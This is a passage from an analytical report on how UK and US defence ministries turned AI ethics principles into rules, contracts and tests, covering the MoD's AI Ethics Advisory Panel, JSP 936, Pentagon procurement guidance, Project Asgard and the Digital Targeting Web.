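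The panel began with ten outsiders. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who studies digital ethics at Oxford, and Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at Portsmouth, attended every meeting. Nick Colosimo of the arms company BAE Systems and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs an analytics firm, each missed one. Tabitha Goldstaub, chair of the government's AI Council, and the international lawyer Dapo Akande each attended two, and Akande is not on the attendance lists after July 2022. Richard Moyes, whose campaign group Article 36 seeks limits on weapons, missed both meetings in the first half of 2024, including the one on JSP 936 and urgent purchases.

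### What happened to the draft principles

Officials had already drafted five principles when the panel first met, so the panel worked from the ministry's structure. Officials had spent more than a year consulting over 120 people from more than 80 organisations, in partnership with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body. Members discussed a revised draft at the second meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2021) of 26 March, and the final version appeared in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The drafts are not public, so the comparison below relies on what members said about them.

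| Draft principle, March 2021 | Points members raised | Published version, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Unclear; overlaps with the law of war; could cover military necessity and environmental damage | Renamed "human-centricity"; mentions military necessity and environmental impacts |
| Accountability | Separate it from responsibility; give human control its own principle | Renamed "responsibility"; still covers accountability and control |
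| Explainability and understanding | Describe the level needed for different uses | Named "understanding"; lists kinds of knowledge, with no levels for particular uses |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Too much about bias; too narrow about harm | Same name; covers privacy and unpredictable systems, but discrimination is still "of particular concern" |
| Reliability | Leave out trust, which is hard to measure | Trust is absent from the principle but appears in the explanation |

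Some of the comments probably changed the text. Taddeo thought a principle of humanity was too uncontroversial to be useful, and Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam also found it problematic. The published replacement requires staff to assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action. The chief scientific adviser asked for the phrase "where reasonably possible" to be clearer, and the final principles omit it. Akande accepted some overlap with the law of war as long as it did not lower the standard the ministry had to meet. The final preamble states that the principles do not supersede existing legal obligations.

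The ministry did not give human control its own principle, and the minutes don't record why. Moyes wanted to separate control from accountability, and so did Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center who later attended in a personal capacity. If a commander signs for software that proposes targets faster than anyone can check them, the commander is accountable but nobody has much control. A separate principle would have made that failure harder to overlook. The published text does require "clearly defined means" of human control, so the members got part of what they wanted. Ekelhof also gave an argument against a separate principle, which was that people delegate control to software in many uses other than weapons.

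Even the panel's chair, Stephen Lovegrove, then Permanent Secretary, did not get everything he asked for. He closed the first meeting by calling for a careful taxonomy of the uses the principles would cover. The published principles contain no taxonomy and apply to everything from the battlefield to the back office, although a separate annex deals with autonomous weapons.

The members' comments did not always favour restraint. At the second meeting they discussed whether the ministry might have an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI, and in the final text the ministry accepts that there may be "a strong ethical case" for doing so. Ekelhof had complained that the draft presented the principles as burdens on defence, and in the 2022 policy the ministry promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. If the panel prompted these passages, its advice made the policy more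 favourable to AI, but officials might well have written them anyway.

The acting chair of the second meeting also asked how the principles might constrain defence. The ministry blacked out two of the four points recorded from this discussion, which would be the best evidence of whether officials expected the principles to limit what defence could do.

The text was nearly final by October 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2021) of the third meeting, officials reported "minor wording changes" in response to the panel's written comments and planned to publish later that month. Publication was then delayed by eight months, and the panel did not meet in that time.

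### Autonomous weapons

The published policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy therefore allows weapons much like the French SALIA, although the British government has refused to adopt a formal definition of an autonomous weapon.

The panel had little to do with this policy. In October 2021 officials agreed to review whether the document should include material on autonomous weapons, which may have affected whether the annex appeared. But according to the policy, the panel was not involved in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) shows that members discussed the "subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate involvement a month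 after the policy was published. It is unclear whether they had seen the new wording in draft.

### The drafts that became JSP 936

The ministry took much longer to turn the principles into instructions. In October 2021 members asked whether an independent body could check projects and how much ethical auditing the ministry needed. In July 2022 Lee suggested legal and ethical checklists, and Colosimo wanted a chart of compliance at each stage of a project. Taddeo preferred a method for weighing trade-offs to detailed rules. Jaya-Ratnam said that policy lagged behind practice. The ministry has redacted nearly all of what officials presented on implementation that day.

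At the next meeting, in April 2023, Moore-Bick brought a draft whose title and contents are also blacked out. He said it described an "idealised end state", according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023). The cover note of JSP 936 calls the rules an "ideal end state", so the draft was probably an early version of them. Moyes said there was not yet a clear direction. Jaya-Ratnam pointed out that people could use a system unethically even if it met every safety requirement, and asked whether the assurance rules had missed this.

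Officials told the panel in September that they had revised the April documents using its feedback, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023). Members then heard about three projects, on surveillance, command and control, and predicting where service personnel would be redeployed. They wanted risk management to continue whenever a project changed hands, for example from developers to operational users.

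In this situation, JSP 936 requires the officer responsible for AI in the organisation handing over a system to make sure the recipient has proper lines of accountability. The officer receiving it must understand and accept the risk. This is the closest match between a member's comment and a binding rule. If the April draft lacked the rule, the match would be strong evidence that the comment influenced the final text, but the draft is not public. The final rules also extend ethical checks into industry, as members wanted, but the CDEI recommended something similar at the same meeting.

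By May 2024 the ministry had issued JSP 936 internally. Officials told the panel that they wanted advice on carrying it out rather than comments on its text, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). Members warned against treating ethical risk assessment as a box-ticking exercise. They also doubted that the ministry should accept less reliable systems in order to buy them quickly. The public version followed in November 2024, 29 months after the principles.

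### What the rules require

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a Joint Service Publication, a document that gives direction and guidance to the whole ministry and all the armed forces. Its first part uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. That part covers decision support systems as well as weapons, but not low-risk uses of ordinary office software.

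Project teams must assess ethical risk at the start and again after any change large enough to alter the risks. They combine the likelihood of harm with its severity to produce a rating, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
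| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other organisation running the project |

The rating is for the risk that remains once safeguards are "working as intended". Suppose a team thinks target-ranking software poses a severe risk because it could mistake civilians for fighters. The team adds a rule that an officer must check every result, counts the check as effective and lowers the rating to moderate. The service can then approve the software on its own. If tired officers later stop checking, the rating was wrong from the start, and the senior officials who should have examined the project may never have seen it.

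If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the rules also require the ministry to halt development or deployment safely until it can manage the risk. The ministry must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits, including ethical ones. These requirements go further than anything in the 2022 principles. But officials decide when a risk has become unacceptable, and they don't have to consult the panel.

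Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Engineers must test a system across its intended operating conditions, including rare cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. The Pentagon's lawyers cut this kind of robustness from the American principle. Suppliers must show that they can deliver reliable AI, and the ministry must not adopt AI if checking it properly would be too uncertain.

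Several provisions soften these duties. Teams that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note says that many supporting tools are still in development and tells organisations to plan how they will comply. The independent ethical checks that members discussed in 2021 are recommended, not required, for large, risky or regular AI work.

Officials told the panel that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets would have to cover training, skills and technical checks. By September 2024 the Ministry of Defence had appointed 18 responsible officers, according to its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*. This suggests that the ministry wanted more than respectable principles.

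### Taddeo's evidence and the Lords report

Taddeo gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April 2023, eight days after the panel's fifth meeting (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked how the ministry chose the panel's members, whether it funded any of the academics and what effect their advice had. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* quotes much of the exchange.

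Taddeo called the panel a good effort in the right direction, but said its discussions were too short to "even scratch the surface" of many issues. She said "all we have done" so far was receive drafts and give feedback. She wanted another board to lead in putting the principles into practice, with "a stick" in the form of the power to veto or review operations.

Her criticism carries some weight because she had reasons to be kind to the ministry, whose research laboratory funded some of her work. She also had her own proposal to promote, and presented the panel with a method for an ethics board with more decision-making power. Under this method, a project's risk would determine how far it could fall short of an ethical requirement. Officials called the proposal a useful vision, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024), but JSP 936 created no such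 board.

Most members had not wanted such powers for the panel itself. In July 2022 they broadly agreed that it should remain a "community of expertise", partly to protect their independence. They also noted that with formal powers they would have to declare their interests in companies. This objection was odd, because the terms of reference already required members to disclose conflicts of interest and the ministry to publish them. In May 2024 officials were still planning to collect these declarations. That September another member, David Whetham of King's College London, presented an AI ethics training tool that his team was making under a ministry contract it had won in open competition. Nothing suggests impropriety, but Browne's question about funding was fair.

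In December 2023 the Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*. The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It told the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel's remit to cover autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict.

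The Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted that there was more to do on transparency. It replied that the panel's existing terms of reference already covered both subjects. If so, the terms left the ministry free to consult the panel about autonomous weapons before 2022. The government also named the panel among the ways it sought different views on such weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 statement that the panel had no part in that policy, and it comes close to using the panel to legitimise the policy.

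### How the minutes became public

Under the panel's terms of reference, the minutes would not be published but would be subject to freedom of information law. In October 2021 members asked the Ministry of Defence to publish their names, and it did so in the 2022 policy. Taddeo told the Lords that members raised transparency "whenever we meet". They seem to have made no progress towards getting the minutes published for almost two years.

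Drone Wars UK obtained the terms of reference and the records of the first five meetings through a freedom of information request, and published them in about August 2023. Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, appeared before the Lords committee on 7 September. Eight days later he told the panel that the ministry wanted to publish minutes routinely. It had published minutes by May 2024. The panel's members had argued for publication, but the timing suggests that outside pressure mattered more.

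Drone Wars UK concluded from the papers that the ministry's work was moving at "a snail's pace" and that its commitment was waning, because senior officials were letting subordinates chair meetings and the meetings were repeatedly postponed. It treated the missing implementation rules as the decisive test. That reading was reasonable in 2023, but later events only partly supported it. The ministry issued the rules the following year, and the Second Permanent Secretary chaired the next five meetings.

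The campaigners also objected to Whetham's remark that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles", arguing that principles are pointless if they never get in the way of unethical conduct. He may only have meant that developers would avoid principles they regarded as a nuisance, but this is unclear from the one-line record.

The first set of minutes names the critics of each principle. The minutes from September 2023 onwards have no visible redactions, but they seldom attribute comments, so readers usually cannot tell whether a warning came from a weapons campaigner, an arms company or a general.

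### Did the panel "underpin" the principles?

The ministry has claimed that the panel's expertise "underpinned" its principles, and has called the panel's role in developing them "crucial" and "instrumental". Taddeo described panel members receiving drafts and commenting on them. Both accounts could be true, since comments can transform a draft, but the panel's comments seem to have changed the principles moderately. The ministry had five principles before the panel met and five afterwards, on much the same subjects. The panel probably influenced two of the new names and several sentences of explanation, and it may have helped to broaden the idea of harm. None of these changes appears to have cost the ministry money, taken up its time or reduced its capability.

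The panel was one of several contributors. The 2022 policy credits more than 100 expert stakeholders and the CDEI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, commented on drafts of the accompanying AI strategy and saw its recommendations reflected in the published documents. Taddeo's description is therefore more accurate for the principles than "underpinned", which gives the panel too much credit.

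The case that the panel influenced JSP 936 is stronger but harder to prove. The panel discussed implementation for more than two years before the ministry issued the rules, and officials said they revised drafts in response. But the ministry has withheld the contents of the most relevant draft and most of the members' reactions to it. NATO allies were also working on standards for responsible AI, and the Lords committee was pressing the ministry to act.

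Officials wrote the minutes, and the second set mostly lists questions beginning with "whether", so readers cannot tell who wanted what or whether anyone agreed. The written comments that followed that meeting are not public. Even complete minutes would not show whether an engineer or a commander did anything differently.

### December 2025

In February 2025 officials said they intended to present an analysis of the annual assurance statements at the next meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The panel did not meet again for more than nine months, and the record of that meeting includes no such presentation. The responsible officers did produce a public report that year, though, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A reorganisation of the ministry had left it unclear who would chair the panel, so the chief scientific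 adviser, Tim Dafforn, stood in as chair.

Officials were planning to revise the 2022 policy and asked what it should cover. Members wanted more on AI agents, cyber security and the ethical risks of not using AI. They also wanted the ministry to give people practical ways to disagree with a machine. Some thought the government's 2025 defence review had missed an opportunity to recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping international rules. They told the ministry that it should hold more frequent meetings if it wanted to engage credibly with these issues, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

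Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who had testified alongside Taddeo in 2023, then spoke about decision support systems in targeting. Such a system might label a civilian as a fighter, but the error causes harm only if a person believes the label and acts on it. He therefore argued that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the software's output.

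Participants in the discussion that followed said that software used long before a strike, for instance to sort intelligence, can shape the final decision without anyone noticing. They added that if machines also take over legal and ethical checks, human judgment may gradually shrink to whatever the system's design allows. One suggestion was that future doctrine could require units to track where several AI systems had each contributed to small steps towards a decision, and who had checked them.

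The ministry was by then planning a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, commanders and weapons, which would make such tracking more useful and more difficult. The minutes do not mention the web. They end with three actions, none of which dealt with decision support systems: Colosimo would share a recent speech, officials would draw up a schedule of future meetings, and members would send any further thoughts on the policy.

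## Contracts and tenders: whether the principles reached suppliers

When the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020, Shanahan said he was not suggesting enforcement at the beginning. He wanted to ask companies whether they could address each one "at some point along the way" through development and testing, according to Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles* (2020). A company can agree to that without changing its product. The principles bind a supplier only if it must meet them to win the contract, deliver the product or get paid.

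### Where a purchase can bind

An ethical requirement can enter a purchase at four points. The table shows how one requirement, that the system be "reliable", could apply at each point in a hypothetical purchase of software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video.

| Point in the purchase | Wording that binds little | Wording that binds | What the supplier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | The software should be reliable | It must work in snow, in towns and against decoys | Having no product that fits |
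| Scoring of bids | Bidders should describe their approach to ethics | Bidders must submit test results for these conditions or drop out | Losing the competition |
| Contract clause | The supplier will have regard to the AI principles | The supplier must hand over its test data and allow inspections | Breach of contract |
| Acceptance test | The supplier will demonstrate reliability | The software must find 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles and flag no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 | No payment until it passes |

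An ethics requirement can look firm in a tender but have little effect once bids are scored. If ethics counts for five points out of 100, a firm with no ethics plan can make up the loss with a slightly lower price, which it could not do if ethics were a condition of entry.

Officials sometimes list ethical principles beside technical standards. An engineering standard for a cable states the load the cable must bear and how to test it, but the principle that a system be "reliable" sets no such threshold or test. An official who is unconvinced by a supplier's account of its testing therefore has no agreed ground for withholding payment.

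Choosing the pass mark is an ethical decision, and an easy one to get wrong. Suppose drones film 100 armoured vehicles and 50,000 civilian ones in a day. Software that just meets the test in the table would flag 90 armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so more than a third of its proposed targets would be civilian. Whether that is tolerable depends on how carefully officers check the list, and none of the Pentagon's five principles settles the question. The test is also expensive, because the supplier would have to run the software on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

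The board's principles also compete with speed and cost. *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that engineers usually meet some objectives at the expense of others. It urged the Pentagon to decide which trade-offs it would accept for AI and who had the authority to make them. If nobody has that authority, the delivery date will usually take priority over the principles.

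Contract terms can restrict the buyer as well as the supplier, which is what the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic later fought over.

### The 2020 warfighting tender

The Joint AI Center soon went further than Shanahan's remarks suggested. In spring 2020 it put the principles into the statement of work in a request for proposals for its Joint Warfighting National Mission Initiative, according to FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles*. A statement of work sets out what the winning firm must do, so the principles carried much more weight there than they would have in a preamble. A spokesman said the center's policy team would give guidance throughout the purchase and development on areas where it expected suppliers to comply.

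The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won the five-year, $800 million order on 18 May 2020, twelve weeks after the Pentagon adopted the principles. Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, said it was one of the first times the department had begun to put such policies into practice, MeriTalk reported. He also mentioned a "huge internal debate" about how to turn the principles into code.

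This is the best American evidence that the board's ideas reached a major supplier. The statement of work followed closely from the board's report, by way of Esper's adoption, and the department had no department-wide AI principles to include before February. Officials also seem to have argued about what the requirement meant, which suggests they took it seriously.

It is much less clear that Booz Allen had to do anything differently. The center did not publish the tender and declined to share the guidance it was giving contractors, so outsiders cannot check whether the principles came with a test, a required document or only a general expectation. Mulchandani described the clause as something the center was "trying out". Booz Allen was the prime systems integrator, according to ASDNews' *GSA, Defense Department's Joint AI Center Select Booz Allen* (2020), which means it assembled the work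 of others as well as its own. The requirement would also have had to appear in a subcontract to reach an engineer training a model at a smaller firm.

There seems to be no public record of what happened to the clause after the award. The order was due to run until about May 2025, long enough for many deliveries, and evidence that the center rejected even one of them under the principles would show that the principles were enforced. The clause probably did not become standard. In 2022 officials were still "identifying entry points" for responsible AI in the purchasing process, according to a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had taken over the Joint AI Center (CDAO, 2022). They would have had less need to do this if the 2020 clause had already been a model for other contracts.

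### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office separate from the Defense Innovation Board, buys prototypes from commercial companies. It publishes a problem statement of about two pages, aims to sign a contract within 90 days and runs the prototype for one to two years. If the prototype meets its criteria, the military can buy it at scale.

Jared Dunnmon, the Defense Innovation Unit's technical director for AI, said at a 2022 event that companies asked what they actually had to do as soon as the Pentagon released its AI ethics principles (Brookings, 2022). The unit began work on an answer in March 2020 and published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021, after collaborating with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

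The guidelines consist largely of worksheets for three stages:

- **Planning.** The project team defines the task, the measure of performance and a benchmark. It checks who owns the data and where they came from, identifies the users and the person responsible for the mission, estimates possible harms, and plans how to return to an earlier version if the system fails.
- **Development.** The team guards against manipulation of the data, decides who may change the system and certify the changes, and prepares for outside audits.
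- **Deployment.** The team keeps checking the data, the harms and the system's functions for as long as the system is in use.

The benchmark is a useful addition. Dunnmon said that a mediocre AI system can be valuable where people currently do a task badly, while a very good one may add nothing where they already do it well. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended benchmarks that included comparisons with humans, but Hicks's 2021 memo left them out. The unit may have got the idea from the board or from machine learning, where engineers routinely measure against a baseline.

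Heather Roff told the same event that she was primary author of the board's principles, and that she and the board had anticipated much of the unit's approach. She thought the guidelines did "good homage" to her work. She had a reason to see her influence in them, but Dunnmon's account supports her on the main point, because the companies' questions were about the principles. Without the principles, the unit would probably still have checked its suppliers' data and testing, but it would have had less reason to write the checks down as an ethics process.

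FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* reports that Dunnmon said the worksheets could go into statements of work and contractual milestones, which would make them binding. The unit's spokesperson described the guidelines as "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021).

The Defense Innovation Unit's own review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, reports that 11 suppliers with active prototypes tried the guidelines that year. A contract might require a company to comply, but the company usually proved compliance by completing a worksheet that the unit accepted. The review recommended telling suppliers that the process was "focused less on compliance" than on bringing problems into the open. A result counted as successful if the team had identified and documented those problems, even if nobody had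 solved them.

A firm could therefore report that its software often confuses ambulances with army trucks, describe the danger fully and still complete the process. This is defensible, because the unit wanted companies to admit weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual penalties, and a firm that expects to lose money over an honest answer will give a vague one. But somebody else then has to decide whether the problem is bad enough to stop the project, and the worksheet alone does not require anyone to do so.

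The process changed what some suppliers disclosed. One firm was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared exposing commercial secrets. The unit promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the firm's metrics instead of its source code. This resolved the concern. Other firms first sent answers too short for the unit to judge whether the firms complied. A buyer who had asked only for a commitment to the principles might have accepted both responses.

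The direct workload for suppliers was small. The unit estimated two to six hours for each worksheet or stage, or roughly 6 to 18 hours over the three stages, though high-risk projects could take much longer. The unit's own workload was larger, because it gave each project a programme manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team. It called the demand on staff "considerable". It also recommended including the suppliers' tasks in the initial statement of work, so that firms could plan and charge for them, and considering them when choosing between bids. Suppliers that understood responsible AI had tended to perform better overall, but with 11 suppliers, this may only mean that competent firms also handle the paperwork well.

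After deployment the checks became much weaker. Military customers rarely set aside money to monitor a model in use, and the Pentagon often relied on suppliers to monitor themselves. The unit knew of no training anywhere in defence on how to audit an AI system already in service. Most suppliers that reached deployment were slow or hesitant to share their plans for running and updating their models unless the government specifically required it. This is fairly direct evidence that contract wording matters, since suppliers under the same principles shared less when the requirement was missing.

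The guidelines state that some proposed systems may have no route to responsible deployment, and that deciding not to pursue one "should be an acceptable outcome". The nearest example of a cancellation is in Dunnmon's interview with Federal News Network. He said that some people had looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and doubted it was worth it, and that the unit had told them they might be right. If those people dropped their plans, the guidelines prevented some bad purchases by the Pentagon. But Dunnmon did not name a project, and the objection he described was to the cost of upkeep. The 2022 review does not name a cancelled project either.

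Most of this experience also came from projects other than weapons. The guidelines report contained two case studies, one on healthcare and one on countering foreign influence campaigns, according to the supplier Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*. The guidelines covered only the unit's own purchases, a small fraction of what the military buys. Roff worried that after a successful prototype, pressure to acquire quickly leaves less thought for training people and fitting the system into a larger force.

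### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, looked at the rest of the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had neither concrete plans nor a timetable for doing so. The army, navy and air force had no guidance of their own, though military officials told the auditors that it would help. Some offices had written their own advice, which the auditors described as "informal and internal documents" that did not set policy, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Watchdog Says DoD Needs Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*.

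The GAO asked 13 companies how they buy AI successfully and compared their answers with Pentagon practice. It did not check compliance with the ethical principles, but the gap it found matters for them because contracting officers work from purchasing guidance. In June 2023, more than three years after the Pentagon adopted the principles, an officer buying AI for the army still had no official instructions on how to write them, or anything else specific to AI, into a contract.

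One of the companies' main concerns was intellectual property and data rights, which the "traceable" principle depends on. If the Pentagon buys a model without the right to see its training data, the department's auditors may be unable to find out why the model fails. The government would then have to negotiate for access with a supplier that has already won the contract.

The Pentagon agreed with all four recommendations. The GAO's status notes, which run to May 2025, still list every one as open:

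| Who should issue guidance | Status | Progress reported |
|---|---|---|
| The whole department | Open, partly addressed | AI adoption strategy in November 2023; draft decision aid under internal review in May 2025 |
| Army | Open | No further information on timing by March 2025 |
| Navy | Open | Waiting for department guidance in February 2025, though several commands had begun drafting |
| Air force | Open | Expected to finish by January 2026 |

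The GAO had told the services to act after the department did, so the department's late guidance held up the other three documents. Slow administration explains the delay better than hostility to ethics does, since guidance on price and data rights was equally late. Hicks had ordered in 2021 that military requirements include responsible AI, but four years later the guidance that might have extended this to contracts was unfinished.

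### Project Asgard

Britain had its compulsory rules in place before it made one of its most important AI purchases. Michael Gibson, deputy head of the Ministry of Defence's AI and autonomy unit, told the Brookings event in January 2022 that the ministry could not set up "cottage industries" to manage AI ethics separately, and would instead build the checks into its normal processes for buying, safety and doctrine. About 200 AI projects were already under way at that point, and the ministry had not yet published its principles.

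JSP 936 followed in November 2024 and required suppliers to show they can deliver reliable AI. Seven months later, under a programme called Asgard, the ministry published a tender for software to help the army find and strike targets. Because the tender came after the requirement, the purchase is a fair test of Gibson's plan.

The ministry named 26 companies for a four-year arrangement in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older defence companies such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general suppliers such as BT, Oracle and Deloitte. The arrangement concerns the "Decide" step between sensing a target and striking it. Its five parts cover data integration, "accelerators", applications, storage and computing near the front line, and services. The ministry says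 Asgard has more than £1 billion in funding.

The arrangement is a framework under which the ministry chooses a pool of suppliers and then gives them specific orders. Ethical requirements could appear in the framework's general terms, in the orders or in both. The orders matter more because the ministry can use them to specify what a given piece of software must do and how the ministry will test it. A framework clause that commits 26 very different firms to responsible AI would have the same weakness as the word "reliable".

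In the material Computer Weekly quotes, the ministry describes the purpose as rapid targeting and finding enemy targets at greater distances. The government's 2025 defence review set a goal of increasing lethality tenfold over ten years. When the magazine asked what the ministry was doing to prevent a rise in civilian casualties, the ministry did not answer. This is only weak evidence that the contracts lack safeguards, because ministries often ignore journalists and advertise performance before restrictions. But the ministry has a numerical target for lethality, and suppliers will find it easier to design for that than for responsibility unless the orders contain numerical targets for both.

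Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* argued that such programmes were rapidly outstripping political and legal debate. The group's director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions would erode human oversight and inevitably mean more civilian deaths. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since outdated information also kills civilians. In 2026, an American strike on Iran hit a girls' school that had been part of a naval compound until 2016. Computer Weekly reported at least 165 deaths, and Amnesty International and The New York Times suggested that the military had relied on outdated information. Nobody has confirmed that AI selected the school. A contract could require targeting software to block any target whose file nobody has updated within a set period, which would slow an attack only where the information was old.

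### The Digital Targeting Web and the case for speed

The Digital Targeting Web, unlike Asgard, is meant to link all the armed forces. The government committed to a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Its leaders want British forces by 2030 to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

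The military argument for faster targeting is that a mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. If a drone operator's report has to pass through several headquarters before it reaches the artillery, the launcher will be gone and may fire again at British troops or a city. An army that finds targets slowly would also fail to find enough of them against a large opponent such as Russia. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* quotes one European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day.

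Reviewing 3,000 targets a day for five minutes each would take 250 hours of work, or about 31 officers on eight-hour shifts. Ten officers would have 96 seconds per target. Either review time may be defensible, depending on the target and on what others have already checked. But if the ministry specifies 3,000 targets a day and no review time, the amount of human judgment each strike receives will in effect depend on how many officers are on duty.

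RUSI's researchers support faster targeting but want legal and ethical safeguards, including clear frameworks for "meaningful human control" over automated work. They also advise the ministry to publish the targeting web's technical architecture and standards, which would guide purchasing. Those standards are probably the cheapest place to put an ethical requirement. If every program that joins the web has to record who approved a target, how long they took and what evidence they saw, firms will build that in from the start. Adding it later would mean renegotiating with each firm. Companies have already begun to prepare. The ministry's targeting organisation held an industry day for the web in March 2026, and firms use such briefings to decide what to develop before a tender appears.

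The ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, and its 2022 rule on "context-appropriate human involvement" still applies. Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The rule applies only to weapons, and software that recommends targets may not count as part of a weapon until the targeting web connects it to a missile battery. No single supplier will then have sold the ministry an autonomous weapon, so the ministry cannot rely on checking each contract separately. JSP 936 covers decision support, so it is a better safeguard here than the better-known 2022 rule.

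Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raised concerns about human control in the British plans and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, even a well-written contract would be weaker, because the ministry could accept software with a one-in-1,000 error rate and never learn that the rate in the field was ten times higher.

Ministers are now re-examining the rule on human involvement. Some officials want that involvement to be optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but also an ability to "take the human out of the loop when required".

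The way the ministry buys the software will affect how much that decision matters. If a program cannot send a target to a weapon without an officer's approval, removing the officer means paying a supplier to rebuild part of it, which takes time and leaves a record. If approval is a setting, a commander can switch it off in seconds. A ministry that wants to be able to change its mind later will buy the setting, much as the French committee recommended in asking for levels of automation that commanders could adjust. Its engineers could still restrict who may change the setting, for how long and in which area, but only if the purchase order includes those limits.

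## Tests, audits and practitioners' accounts

Buyers can learn whether software is reliable only by testing it, even when the contract requires reliability. If the advisers' principles changed military AI, there should be a testing procedure that reflects them, signs that staff follow it, and at least one system that someone altered, delayed or rejected as a result. There is good public evidence that such procedures exist in both the United States and Britain. There is little evidence that staff follow them, and most of it comes from officials describing their own work. Almost no cases of a system being changed as a result have been documented.

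### What the board wanted from testers

Under the Defense Innovation Board's "reliable" principle, a system should be tested throughout its life, and several of the board's 12 recommendations dealt with how to do this. The board asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, to assess what the Pentagon could already test. MITRE found that many AI projects had few or no tools to support testing. The Pentagon also lacked tools for validating a model, which means checking that it suits its intended use.

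MITRE advised the Pentagon to borrow commercial methods where it could, but not all of them. For example, an online shop can release two versions of its software to see which works better with customers, but a military that did this with targeting software would be experimenting on its own troops.

The Defense Innovation Board wrote that checking every interaction between several AI systems "may in fact be impossible", and that the amount of assurance should depend on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Some of its advice predated the board. In 2016 the Defense Science Board had called for a new approach to testing autonomous systems throughout their life cycle. AI software also falls under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking that software meets its specification and its users' needs.

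### The testing manual

The Pentagon's fullest response is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, five years after the board's vote. It came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an office that Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. For an AI system, the work goes roughly like this:

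1. **Planning.** The test strategy includes "cards", short documents that record where the data came from and what the model can and cannot do. It sets out the measures of performance and shows how the system aligns with the Pentagon's five AI principles.
2. **Access.** Testers work with the programme manager to write contracts that let them see the supplier's training data, models and safety documents.
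3. **Data.** The testers keep one set of test data that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples as well as faulty inputs.
4. **Trials.** Testers examine the model, then the complete system with its operators. They check whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. They also attack it, for example with corrupted data or inputs designed to deceive it.
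5. **Use.** After fielding, testers watch for changes in the data or the system that call for new tests. They also support ways to disengage it or return to an earlier version.

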